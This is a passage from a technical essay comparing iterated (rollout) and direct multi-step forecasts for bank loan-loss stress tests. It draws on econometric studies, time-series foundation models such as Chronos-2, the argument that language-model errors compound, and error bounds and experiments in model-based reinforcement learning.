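A compromise is to train a model to forecast a few quarters ahead and apply it repeatedly. A three-quarter model would reach quarter nine in three steps, and 100 quarters of data contain 33 non-overlapping three-quarter windows.

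### Bias and variance

The usual argument for direct forecasts is that a one-step model is always somewhat wrong. Suppose a loss rate's deviation from its long-run average, d, follows

next d = 0.4 × this quarter's d + 0.4 × last quarter's d + noise

but the modeller's state contains only this quarter's value. The best one-step coefficient is then 0.67. If losses are now one point above average, the rollout puts them 0.44 points above average after two quarters and 0.03 points after nine. On average they will actually be 0.67 points above after two quarters and 0.23 after nine.

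Given enough data, a direct regression on the same single value would give 0.67 and 0.23. It still leaves out last quarter's loss, but it measures persistence over nine quarters instead of inferring it from one. A one-step coefficient between 0.81 and 0.85 would also have been about right at every horizon from two to nine quarters. Ordinary one-step training doesn't produce such a coefficient because it predicts the next quarter less well, which is one reason to train on several steps at once.

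The argument for rollouts is that they have lower variance, meaning the forecast depends less on the particular sample of data. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, summarise the theory for linear models. With unlimited data, a direct forecast that uses too few past values is at least as accurate as a rollout that uses the same ones. If both use enough past values, they are equally accurate. With limited data and enough past values, the rollout is more accurate, because one-step training estimates the coefficients more precisely.

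Simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, by Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, were consistent with the theory. Step-by-step forecasts did better in small samples and at long horizons, but direct forecasts could do better when the model had the wrong dynamics. All three conditions probably apply in a stress test, which has a small sample and a long horizon, so the theory doesn't show which method is better there.

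In simulations, *Forecasting unstable processes* (2006) found that using the wrong number of past values in a one-step model had only a marginal effect on accuracy, while treating too many shocks as permanent made long-range forecasts much less accurate. This may be relevant to the Fed's corporate-loan model, which carries each change in the default probability forward in full. If default probabilities tend to return to normal levels, that assumption could hurt the model's accuracy more than a missing lag would.

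### The evidence from 170 economic series

Marcellino and colleagues compared the two methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, housing, interest rates and prices. They predicted each series from its own past, refitting the models every month on data available at the time. They forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, starting in 1979 for most series.

They set the number of past months in each model in four ways: fixed at four, fixed at twelve, chosen by the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), or chosen by the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), which usually gives a larger number. The table shows the mean squared error of the direct forecast divided by that of the rollout, averaged over all the series. Values above 1 favour the rollout. The last two columns show how often each method produced the most accurate of the eight forecasts, and they add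 up to more than 100% because of ties.

| Months ahead | Four lags | Twelve lags | BIC | AIC | Rollout best | Direct best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 70% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 75% | 31% |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 79% | 25% |
| 24 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 81% | 22% |

Rollouts were more often more accurate than direct forecasts as the horizon lengthened, the opposite of what compounding error alone would produce. Their average advantage was small, though. A squared-error ratio of 1.10 means the typical direct error was about 5% larger. In the worst tenth of series, direct forecasts had squared errors at least 20% higher at 24 months, however the number of lags was set.

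The exception was a group of 35 series on prices, wages and money. With four lags, direct forecasts of these series had squared errors 13% lower than step-by-step forecasts at 12 months and 10% lower at 24. With twelve lags, the advantage disappeared. Marcellino and colleagues attribute this to the long memory of these series, which a four-month model can't capture. So direct forecasting partly compensated for history missing from the model's inputs, and adding that history to the one-step model worked about as well.

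Marcellino and colleagues also tested 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of series, using past values of both series to predict each one. The results were similar, with average ratios of 1.06 to 1.16 at 24 months.

### Forecasts along a given path

Those forecasts used no information about the future. A stress test is a *conditional forecast*, which takes the future path of some variables as given. McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017) made the closest large comparison in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts*. They note that direct models are very rare in conditional forecasting. They used 121 monthly US series and again drew 2,000 pairs, predicting each series in a pair from the past of both and the actual future path of the other.

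Their direct model is the linear version of F_h, with every future value of the conditioning variable as a separate input. Their step-by-step model is a *vector autoregression*, which predicts both variables one month ahead from their recent values. It first forecasts both variables without using the conditioning variable's given path. It then corrects the target's forecast according to how far the given path departs from the predicted one, using the past correlation between the two variables' forecast errors.

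The ratios below, which again divide direct squared error by rollout squared error, are for models with four lags.

| Series predicted | Forecast period | Training data from | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1979–2002 | 1959 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| All | 2003–2016 | 1959 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| All | 2003–2016 | 1984 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Prices, wages and money | 1979–2002 | 1959 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
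| Prices, wages and money | 2003–2016 | 1959 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Prices, wages and money | 2003–2016 | 1984 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The results for 1979 to 2002 resemble those of Marcellino and colleagues. In the later period, the rollout's overall advantage shrank, and it nearly vanished when the training data began in 1984. Direct forecasts of prices, wages and money then had 22% lower squared errors at 24 months, which means typical errors were about 12% smaller. The difference was not statistically significant for most individual pairs.

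McCracken and McGillicuddy also tested 150 systems of three variables, each with one real variable, such as output or employment, one nominal variable, such as prices, and one financial variable. When the training data began in 1984, direct forecasts of the nominal variables sometimes cut squared errors by half or more compared with step-by-step forecasts. For the real variables, neither method was clearly better.

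The reason direct forecasts improved is unclear. In 1984 the US economy was entering a long calm period, the Great Moderation. If direct forecasts do better because one-step models are misspecified, the misspecification should have worsened in that period, but McCracken and McGillicuddy found fewer signs of it in the later data. They suggest instead that direct models, being simpler, forecast better when the data contain little predictable movement.

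This second explanation isn't very convincing for conditional forecasts. With four lags and a 24-month path, the direct equation for a pair has 33 coefficients, while the vector autoregression has 18, plus the variances and correlation of the surprises. The supporting evidence comes from simpler direct models that leave out the future path. Even in those models, fit improved most consistently, relative to the alternative, for real variables, where the gain in forecast accuracy was small.

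The 24-month results are the most relevant to a bank, since a nine-quarter projection covers 27 months. But the series don't include loan losses, and it is hard to say whether a loss rate behaves more like employment or like prices. The conditioning paths also came from real history, so the comparison doesn't measure how either method handles a path more extreme than anything in the data. All the models were linear, so none had a Jensen gap.

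The rollout also differs somewhat from the kind most stress tests use. The Fed's loss equations take the scenario as an input rather than predicting it. McCracken and McGillicuddy cite an earlier study of bank charge-offs that compared such equations with vector autoregressions and found little reason to prefer either.

### When a rollout has the lower bias

The rule that rollouts have more bias and less variance comes mostly from linear models. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, show that it can fail for nonlinear ones. They split the expected squared error into three parts:

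expected squared error = unavoidable noise + structural gap + estimation variance

The *structural gap* is the error that remains even with the best possible coefficients for the chosen type of model. *Estimation variance* is the extra error from estimating those coefficients with limited data.

For a linear model with two lags, recursive and direct forecasts have the same structural gap at two steps. If the one-step rule is b₁ × latest value + b₂ × previous value, the two-step rollout has coefficients b₁² + b₂ on the latest value and b₁b₂ on the previous one. Every possible pair of two-step coefficients corresponds to some choice of b₁ and b₂, so the rollout can match any direct model of the same form.

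If the one-step model also includes a term that multiplies the latest value by the previous one, rolling it out for two steps produces two new terms, the latest value squared and that square times the previous value. A direct model of the same form has neither. The rollout can therefore represent curves that the direct model can't, although its five coefficients are all determined by the one-step model's three. Whether the rollout has a smaller structural gap than the direct model depends on the process that generated the data.

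This result is consistent with the loss-rate example above, where the rollout was badly biased. Green and colleagues define the gap using the coefficients that work best at the final horizon, but ordinary training chooses the ones that work best for the next step. A rollout can therefore have a small structural gap and still perform poorly because one-step training didn't find the best coefficients for the final horizon.

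The rollout can also have a larger estimation variance, because repeated steps can magnify an error in a coefficient. If β is 0.85, the starting loss rate has a weight of 0.85⁹ = 0.23 in quarter nine. An estimate of 0.90 raises that weight to 0.39, and an estimate of 0.80 lowers it to 0.13. Green and colleagues calculate the magnification from the derivatives of the multi-step coefficients with respect to the one-step coefficients.

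Green and colleagues then tested both methods on ETTm1, a standard dataset from electricity transformers. They forecast two steps ahead from 50 past values, using a neural network with only two hidden units, and repeated the training 50 times. The rollout had a lower average error, but its error varied more between runs. This supports the theory in a very narrow setting. They kept the network small so that its limited flexibility would matter. A larger direct network could learn the extra curvature itself, and a two-step test is weak evidence about nine-step forecasts.

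In simulations, Green and colleagues found that rollouts tended to do better when most of the noise came from real shocks that persist, while direct forecasts tended to do better when most of it came from measurement error. Charge-offs contain both kinds of noise. A wave of defaults is a real shock, whereas a large write-off that happens to fall just before a quarter ends behaves more like measurement error.

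### Where the crossover falls

Wang and colleagues suggest using both methods, with the rollout as the main projection and the direct forecast as a check. They say a modeller should switch at what they call the *crossover horizon*, the first h at which the rollout's error bound, ε·Γ_h, exceeds the direct model's largest error. In their simulation of 5,000 borrowers, the errors after twelve months were as follows.

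| Share of each month's loss that persists | Rollout error | Direct error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| 0.85 | 0.236 | 0.063 |
| 1.05 | 597.5 | 743.6 |

When losses faded quickly, the choice of method made almost no difference. At 0.85, the direct forecast became more accurate than the rollout at about month six, and by month twelve its error was about a quarter of the rollout's. This gain is far larger than any average gain in the economic comparisons.

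The large number of borrowers probably accounts for much of the gain. With 5,000 borrowers and 60 months of training data, the twelve-month model had roughly 240,000 examples of how losses persist. But all the borrowers experienced the same economy, and 60 months contain only five separate twelve-month paths. Extra borrowers therefore give a direct model much more evidence about the state but none about other scenarios. The test path was also an ordinary continuation of the simulated economy, so the model wasn't tested on an unfamiliar path.

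At 1.05, where Wang and colleagues recommend direct forecasts, the direct error was 24% larger than the rollout error. Direct forecasts avoid feedback, but that didn't help because neither method's trees could extrapolate to the growing losses.

The formula for the crossover is also hard to apply. The rollout's bound was 5.5 times its actual error in the 0.85 case, which would make a bank switch too early. The direct model's largest error also overstates its average error, which has the opposite effect. A bank can't observe either quantity under stress. It can more simply compare the two methods' actual errors at each horizon on past data, though this finds the crossover only for conditions like those in the past.

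### Time-series foundation models

*Time-series foundation models* are neural networks trained on large collections of series from many fields to forecast new series without further training. This training may partly make up for the shortage of long windows at any one bank. Most of these models predict a block of future values at once, but they differ in how they handle horizons longer than one block. If each block covers P steps, a forecast of H steps takes H/P passes, rounded up.

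Chronos-2, developed mainly at Amazon, can predict up to 1,024 steps in a single pass (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026, *Chronos-2*). It would therefore not need to use its own predictions as inputs in any realistic stress test. It also accepts the known future values of other variables, so a modeller could give it a complete scenario path.

Other models feed predictions back in different ways, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares.

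| Model | Method for long horizons | Forecasts needed for each date |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | One pass, up to 1,024 steps | One |
| TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt | Adds a single forecast to the history, then predicts the next block | One |
| Moirai 2.0 | Continues a separate history for each quantile of the forecast | One per quantile |
| Toto | Adds random draws from the forecast distribution, giving many paths | One per path |

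Adding a single forecast to the history treats it as an observation, so the next block starts with no uncertainty about the past. *Beyond Accuracy* describes this as very harmful to probabilistic forecasts. Toto uses a Monte Carlo rollout, which also avoids the Jensen gap if the random draws have the right distribution.

*Accelerating Time Series Foundation Models with Speculative Decoding* (Subbaraman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes models that work block by block as increasingly the most accurate. More recent results don't fit that description well. On a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Chronos-2 beat TimesFM-2.5, Toto and Moirai 2.0 on average, and it scored 5.2 percentage points higher on point accuracy than the next-best foundation model. These models also differ in size, design and training data, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of feedback.

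Experiments that change only the forecasting method are more informative. *The Power of Architecture* (2025) trained similar networks both ways and found that direct forecasts were significantly better at long horizons. It attributes the difference to accumulated errors and a mismatch between training and use. The step-by-step networks were given only true past values in training but had to work from their own predictions afterwards.

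In *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models*, Kim, Lee and Song (2026) kept Chronos-2 unchanged and varied only how many steps it predicted at a time. None of the fixed schedules they tried beat predicting the whole horizon at once. They also trained a small network to choose a schedule for each forecast. This improved point accuracy by 0.20% over all tasks and by 0.68% on the 19 tasks with the longest horizons.

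If the schedules had been chosen using the true outcomes, the gains would have been 3.25% and 9.13%. This suggests that some series benefit from feedback, but part of the gain must be luck. A search that compares dozens of slightly different forecasts with the truth will find one that comes closest, even if none of the schedules is really better.

*Kairos* (2025) measures how much feeding predictions back into a model's history adds to its error over successive rounds. The Kairos model predicted a series from another electricity-transformer dataset in five rounds of 128 points, adding its median forecasts to the history. A comparison run used the true values instead. In rounds two to five, feeding back predictions raised the average absolute error by 9.8% to 14.9%, with no steady increase from round to round.

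Even this overstates the compounding of model error, because true values reflect shocks that nobody could have predicted, so a perfect model would also do better with them. On this series, at least, feeding back errors for hundreds of steps reduced accuracy fairly little.

None of these tests involved a stress scenario. Chronos-2 has to infer from a bank's history how losses respond to unemployment, and a history without a severe recession contains little evidence about that response. Pretraining may help if the training data included similar relationships, but accuracy on ordinary forecasting tasks doesn't show that it does.

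Chronos-2's output is also awkward for a stress test because it gives quantiles for each date, such as the median and the 99th percentile. Loan losses are usually skewed, with a median below the mean, so adding up the medians for nine quarters would probably understate the expected total. Adding up the 99th percentiles would overstate the 99th percentile of the total, unless the worst outcomes in all nine quarters always occurred together.

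### The argument about language models

Language models also feed back their own output. They write one *token* at a time, a word or part of a word, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In 2022 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this to argue that long answers must go wrong. If each token has a probability e of being an error, then the probability that an answer of n tokens contains none is

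(1 − e)ⁿ

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer would halve about every 70 tokens with a per-token error rate (e) of 1%, and about every 700 with a rate of 0.1%.

The formula treats each step as either right or wrong, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong, whereas the bound ε·Γ_h adds up the sizes of errors and allows them to shrink. Miranda identifies three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. The last matters most. If a model that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of getting back on track at each step, then with e = 1% it will be on track about 91% of the time in the long run. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 500 steps is less than 1%.

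External checks can help a model recover from errors. A program that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again, and a proof checker can reject an invalid step. Errors can also shrink without any check. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, a network can learn steps that reduce earlier errors, so its final answer improves with more steps.

Recent AI systems have not run into the limit that LeCun's argument predicts. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If a 27-hour task took 100,000 tokens and no error could be repaired,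 a system would need an error rate below 0.001% per token to complete it half the time. The results rule out the pessimistic conclusion for tasks with checkable answers, but they don't show how much of the progress comes from making fewer errors and how much from correcting them.

A coding system can check its work by running tests after every change, but a bank running a stress-test rollout has no actual losses to compare with its projections for the third quarter of a hypothetical recession. It can reject impossible results, such as a negative loss rate or accounts that don't balance, but these checks can't detect that a projected loss rate of 0.9% should have been 1.1%.

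Old errors do fade if L is below 1, but each step adds any persistent bias again.

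## Compounding error in model-based reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an *agent*, to choose actions that bring as much reward as possible. A model-based agent learns a one-step model of its surroundings from past experience, then tries actions in rollouts of that model. This avoids much of the expense of trial and error in the real world, which can be very high, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers can usually run the real system afterwards and measure a rollout's error, so the field has many direct measurements of compounding error.

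| Reinforcement learning | Stress test |
|---|---|
| State, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints | State, such as the latest loss rates |
| Actions | The scenario path |
| Reward at each step | Losses in each quarter, with the sign reversed |
| Value, the expected total reward | Cumulative losses |
| Policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state | None |

In an agent's rollout, the policy chooses actions from predicted states, so an error in a predicted state can also change the next action. A stress projection has no policy, and its scenario path stays the same whatever losses the model projects.

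### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma*, first proved by Kearns and Singh in 2002, bounds the error in a learned model's estimate of the total reward a policy will earn. A common version measures one-step error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. Let τ be the largest such distance between the model and the real system over all states and actions, and suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and R.

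Now run the real system and the model side by side from the same state, and link their random draws so that they stay together as often as possible. In any one step they separate with a probability of at most τ, so the chance that they have separated by step t is at most tτ. Paths that are still together earn the same reward, and paths that have separated differ by at most R. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most tτR. Over H steps, that adds up to

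τR(1 + 2 + … + H) = τR × H(H + 1)/2

The horizon enters twice because there are H rewards to predict, and the later predictions accumulate error over more steps. For nine quarters the multiplier is 45. The loan-loss equation with β = 1 gave the same multiplier, since an error of 0.05 points each quarter added up to 2.25 points.

Many agents have no fixed end date, so researchers discount future rewards instead. A reward t steps ahead counts with weight wᵗ, where w is slightly below 1. In this form, the lemma that Luo and colleagues state becomes

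error in total reward ≤ τRw/(1 − w)² + r/(1 − w)

where r is the largest error in the predicted reward itself. The quantity 1/(1 − w) is the *effective horizon*, which is 100 steps when w = 0.99. Errors in the reward are multiplied by the horizon only once because they don't feed into the next state. In a stress test, a mistake in the share of defaulted loans that a bank recovers would behave the same way if the model doesn't carry it forward.

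The lemma's error bound is often too loose to be useful. With w = 0.99 and a one-step distance of only 1%, the bound is 99R, while the agent's maximum return is 100R.

Total variation distance is also a poor fit for loan losses. Suppose next quarter's loss rate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, and the model's average is off by 0.05 points. Then τ is about 0.20, and by the sixth quarter tτ exceeds 1, the largest possible probability. If L were 0.85, the Wasserstein bound of Asadi and colleagues would limit the error in the average to 0.21 points in that quarter.

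Luo and colleagues note that the largest error over all states and actions is hard to measure. They give a second version that uses the average error on the training data but adds a penalty for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. That penalty also grows with the square of the effective horizon. For a bank, the corresponding quantity is the distance between the stress scenario and the historical data, which a good score on past data does not reduce.

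Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) prove another version in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. This version averages the error over the states that the policy visits inside the model and allows the policy to depend on the whole history. A bank would have the usual difficulty measuring this error, because it has no true outcomes for predicted states.

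An agent can also lose reward by choosing the wrong plan. Song and Cai bound this loss, called *planning regret*, at roughly twice the error in predicted reward. The factor is two because the predicted reward can be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one. The bound grows faster than linearly with the horizon if errors grow faster at each step than discounting shrinks them.

### What made errors grow in 2022

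In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested which features of a problem make rollouts inaccurate. Their main system had three variables with the same adjustable persistence, which corresponds to β in the loan-loss equation. The variables also affected one another in a fixed order, with randomly drawn strengths. Every step included a random action and a little noise. They trained neural networks on 100 runs of the system and tested them on another 100.

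When persistence was well below 1, the rollout error soon settled at a steady level, and lowering it below 0.25 made little difference. As persistence approached 1, accuracy worsened quickly. Above 1, the errors grew so fast that Lambert and colleagues couldn't plot them.

This agrees with the bound ε·Γ_h, but persistence alone doesn't determine how far an error grows. Suppose the third variable affects the second, and the second affects the first, each with strength 0.5. With a persistence of 0.9, an error in the third variable can become seven times as large in the first variable before it starts to fade. With a persistence of 0.5, it never reaches half its original size there. A bank with several linked portfolios could see the same temporary growth, even if losses in each portfolio fade on their own.

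Errors can level off even when predictions are useless, because the true state of a stable system stays within a limited range. A model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural networks on the three-variable system. Lambert and colleagues note that, in most cases, predictions were already useless for controlling a robot by the time their errors levelled off. A bank whose rollout error stops growing after five quarters should check whether the model still beats a constant forecast.

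Much of the error in the experiment also came from the effect of the random actions, which changed from run to run and which the networks couldn't learn. Removing this effect cut the error roughly a hundredfold. More noise raised the error but didn't make it grow faster. Enlarging the state from 3 variables to 81 didn't make the error grow faster either, once Lambert and colleagues limited how strongly the variables could affect one another.

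They repeated the comparison on a simulated cart balancing a pole, a robot arm and a quadrotor drone. The size and shape of the errors varied a lot between these systems, and no type of model was consistently best. They concluded that a system's own dynamics often matter much more than the choice of model. The tests support this for conditions like those in the model's training data, but they don't show that the choice is unimportant in a severe scenario, where a random forest and a linear regression can make very different predictions.

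Lambert and colleagues also used recordings from a real 27-gram drone. Models trained on less frequent readings predicted more accurately for the same number of steps, even though each step covered more time. A bank with monthly data might therefore do better with a quarterly model, which reaches the end of a nine-quarter test in 9 steps instead of 27. But the drone's readings were noisy, so some of the gain may have come from a clearer signal in each step.

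### Short rollouts from real states

The best-known way to limit compounding error in this field is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an agent that starts many short rollouts from states it has actually visited, instead of a few long ones from the beginning of the task. These *branched rollouts*, as the paper calls them, let the agent practise the late stages of a task without predicting all the steps that lead to them.

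Their analysis weighs two sources of error. The starting states come from an older policy, so the agent sees too few of the situations its new policy would lead to. A longer rollout reduces this problem but adds more model error. Let p measure how much the policy has changed and m the model's one-step error under the new policy. After simplification, their bound on the error in total reward for rollouts of k steps is

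2R × [wᵏp/(1 − w)² + km/(1 − w)]

Extending the rollout by one step lowers the first term by wᵏp/(1 − w) and raises the second by m/(1 − w). Another step therefore improves the bound only while wᵏp is greater than m.

Janner and colleagues first made a pessimistic assumption about m, the model's error on data from the new policy. They set it to the error on the old policy's data plus 2p, where p measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. Each extra rollout step then adds at least 2p to the error bound and removes at most p, so the best rollout length is zero and the agent shouldn't use the model. They then measured how the model's error changed as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error rose, but more slowly for models trained on more data. With a realistic value of m based on these measurements, short rollouts became worthwhile.

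The agent was tested on simulated robots in tasks lasting 1,000 steps. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the agent learned best when the rollout length rose gradually from 1 step to 15 during training. Keeping it at 1 throughout retained much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but the agent learned better from shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. On a four-legged robot, the agent did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million.

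*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes a later method that estimates where the model is accurate and adjusts the length of each rollout accordingly.

The agent can stop projecting after a few steps because it has a separately learned *value function*, which estimates the reward still to come. A bank can't simply copy this approach, because a nine-quarter stress test needs a projection for every quarter. The bank's nearest equivalent to a value function is a direct forecast of cumulative losses, which would need its own evidence about severe recessions.

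### Long rollouts from a fixed dataset

Janner and colleagues' agent kept collecting real experience while it learned. An *offline* agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, so its position is closer to a bank's. Most offline methods combine short rollouts with a penalty for unfamiliar actions. When Ni and colleagues removed the penalty, short rollouts failed badly.

The table gives scores on three of their datasets, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. "Adaptive" means that each rollout continued until the model's uncertainty became too high.

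| Simulated robot and data | Adaptive | 256 steps | 10 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, recordings from an agent's training | 110.6 | 95.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Walker, recordings of a moderately good policy | 106.4 | 60.2 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Half-cheetah, moderately good and expert policies | 109.5 | 108.0 | 98.7 | 71.2 |

Ni and colleagues attribute the failures to the value function, which tends to overrate actions that are rare in the data. With w = 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a 10-step rollout has a weight of 0.90. After 256 steps, its weight is 0.08, so the agent relies mostly on the rewards predicted by the model. Janner and colleagues' agent probably avoided this problem because it could try an overrated action in the real environment and learn from the result.

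Long rollouts work only if the model's predictions don't explode. Ni and colleagues prevented this with *layer normalisation*, which rescales the values inside a neural network to a fixed overall size. This limits the predicted change in the state at each step to some maximum, M, however extreme the input. After H steps, the predicted state is at most HM from where it started, so it can't keep growing geometrically, although small errors can still do so for a while.

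They tested this with rollouts that resemble a stress test more closely than most in the field. They started the model from the first state in a recording of a simulated robot and gave it the recorded actions in order, so the actions followed a prescribed path that didn't depend on the model's predictions. They tested six sets of networks on three kinds of recordings, with 200 rollouts for each of the 18 combinations. A rollout stopped early only if its numbers became too large for the computer to store.

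Without layer normalisation, the 95th-percentile error exploded in 16 of the 18 combinations and the median error in 12. Neither exploded in any combination when layer normalisation was used. The two combinations that stayed stable without it used networks trained on the broadest data and tested on random actions. Ni and colleagues suggest that those data already included behaviour similar to the random actions, which fits the earlier evidence about training support.

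A bank that uses a neural network could add layer normalisation as an easy protection against absurd projections. But layer normalisation adds no information about losses at 10% unemployment, and a limit on how fast the state can change might hide a real surge in defaults. A wrong projection is also harder to recognise when it stays within a plausible range than when it explodes.

Ni and colleagues trained 100 networks and stopped a rollout once the networks' predictions disagreed more than they did anywhere in the training data. They used this measure of uncertainty only for the cutoff. Many other methods subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the uncertainty, which requires the uncertainty to track the size of the error fairly well. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error size was below 0.6 in 5 of the 18 combinations. A cutoff can still work with a correlation this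 low, provided the uncertainty exceeds the threshold wherever the errors are severe.

Rollouts with the cutoff were often hundreds of steps long. A stricter cutoff, at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, reduced the average score on 12 walking and running datasets from 80.1 to 22.5, again because the agent had to rely more on overestimated values.

These results have some limits as evidence for banks. The method matched or beat the previous best average score on only 7 of 33 datasets, and it was weakest where the recordings covered a narrow range of behaviour, as a bank's data from calm years do. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by checking performance in the true environment, which a stress tester can't do.

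### Predicting several steps at once

An agent can also avoid feeding predictions back into its model within a short stretch by predicting several steps together. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* describes a model that takes the current state and a planned sequence of actions, called a *chunk*, and directly forecasts all the resulting states in one pass. The policy also chooses actions one chunk at a time.

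The researchers tested the method on 19 tasks with a simulated humanoid robot that has 61 action variables. The chunk model's prediction error grew with the number of steps, but much more slowly than that of a one-step rollout. Performance was best with chunks of two or four steps and got worse at five. Luo and colleagues anticipated this trade-off, which direct forecasts also face.

When the researchers kept the policy that chooses chunks but replaced the chunk model with a one-step model, the score for walking fell from 954 to 22 and the score for running from 629 to 10. These drops mostly reflect a problem with training the policy, rather than the harm done by feeding predictions back into the model. The method trains the policy by calculating how each action changes later rewards, which means multiplying the model's Jacobians along the rollout. The researchers attribute the collapse to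 unstable products of those Jacobians. A bank that only runs its model forward wouldn't have this problem.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) applies a similar idea to fixed datasets. Its model directly predicts the state at the end of each chunk of actions, so a long rollout needs fewer predictions. A bank makes the same compromise when it applies a model that forecasts three quarters ahead three times to reach quarter nine. In the humanoid results, the best chunk length was between one step and the longest tested, which suggests that a bank should try more than one length.

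### Planners look for errors

A planner compares many possible actions and picks those with the highest predicted reward. Some rank highly only because the model overestimates their reward, a problem known as *model exploitation*. Suppose 100 actions would all earn the same reward, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the model will overestimate the reward of the top-ranked action by about 2.5. This bias arises even though the errors average zero, because picking the highest prediction favors actions with large positive errors.

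Janner and colleagues checked for model exploitation on Hopper by comparing the rewards their trained policy earned in the model and in the real environment. The two were highly correlated, and across all their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real reward. They think short rollouts give a policy fewer chances to benefit from the model's mistakes. The offline chunk method limits exploitation differently, by considering only chunks drawn from a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour.

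Average errors from reinforcement learning may overstate the problem for a stress test if researchers measured them on paths chosen by a planner, which tends to select paths where the model is too optimistic. A supervisor who prescribes a recession doesn't choose it for that reason, so the projection avoids this selection bias, though it can still be badly wrong.

People's choices can reintroduce selection into a stress test. If a bank has five equally good models with independent errors and reports the one with the lowest projected losses, its projection will be too low on average by about 1.2 standard deviations of the models' error. A bank could also shift its lending towards loans whose losses a supervisor's published model underestimates. An analyst who searches for the most damaging scenario may find one where the model exaggerates losses.

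### Correction from the real world

In other respects, the stress tester is worse off. Janner and colleagues' agent repeatedly acts in the real environment, adds the results to its data and retrains its model. If the policy moves into a region where the model is inaccurate, the agent soon has data from that region. A bank can't collect data this way, because it can't create a recession to find out how its borrowers would behave.

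Many agents also plan again after every real step. The humanoid agent in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* chooses a chunk of actions, carries out only the first and then observes the new state. Errors about the later steps matter only if they change that first action, and each observation removes the accumulated error in the state. A stress test, by contrast, has to run for nine quarters from one observed state. The bank's new starting point next year won't correct the projection it has already made.

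A stress test must also estimate the size of losses accurately, whereas an agent only needs a model that ranks actions correctly. A model that understates every loss by 20% could still lead an agent to the best action, but it would give a bank the wrong capital ratio. High scores in reinforcement learning are therefore only indirect evidence that long rollouts are accurate. The state errors measured by Lambert and colleagues and by Ni and colleagues are more relevant.

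### Which lessons carry over

Ni and colleagues' test with recorded actions corresponds to scoring a bank's rollouts on past data, with historical values as the scenario. The bank should look at the worst rollouts as well as the median, because in 4 of the 18 robot combinations the median remained stable while the 95th percentile exploded. But the bank's nine-quarter periods overlap, so it can't estimate the extremes as well as a robotics laboratory can.

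Lambert and colleagues' results are a reason to examine how strongly losses persist before comparing many model types. If a small change in the starting loss rate still matters after nine quarters, a slightly better one-step score may not help much. Their comparison with a constant forecast is also worth copying.

The advice to keep rollouts short doesn't apply in general. Short rollouts worked for agents that had a usable value estimate and could correct it with new experience. Without new data or a penalty for unfamiliar actions, they led to some of the worst scores in Ni and colleagues' experiments.

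An uncertainty cutoff is more promising, but a bank would have to calculate model disagreement from the scenario values as well as the state, since either can fall outside the training data. Models of the same type can also agree and be wrong. A hundred random forests trained on unemployment below 7.5% would all level off near that point, so they might disagree very little at 10%.

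## Training methods that make rollouts more stable

Ordinary training minimises the error of a single step from a true state, but most steps in a rollout start from predicted states. Several training methods are meant to address this mismatch, either by scoring the model's predictions several steps ahead or by making the model less sensitive to errors in its state. Lower sensitivity makes a rollout more stable, but in a stress test it can also make the effects of a shock fade from the projection when they would really have lasted.

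### Losses over several steps

A *multi-step loss* keeps the one-step model but scores its rollouts. For the loan-loss equation, ordinary training chooses c, β and γ to minimise

sum over t of (y_(t+1) − c − βy_t − γx_(t+1))²

where y is the loss rate and x is unemployment. For a multi-step loss, the modeller starts a rollout at each past quarter t, with ŷ_t = y_t, and feeds it the historical unemployment rates:

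ŷ_(t+k) = c + βŷ_(t+k−1) + γx_(t+k)

The coefficients then minimise

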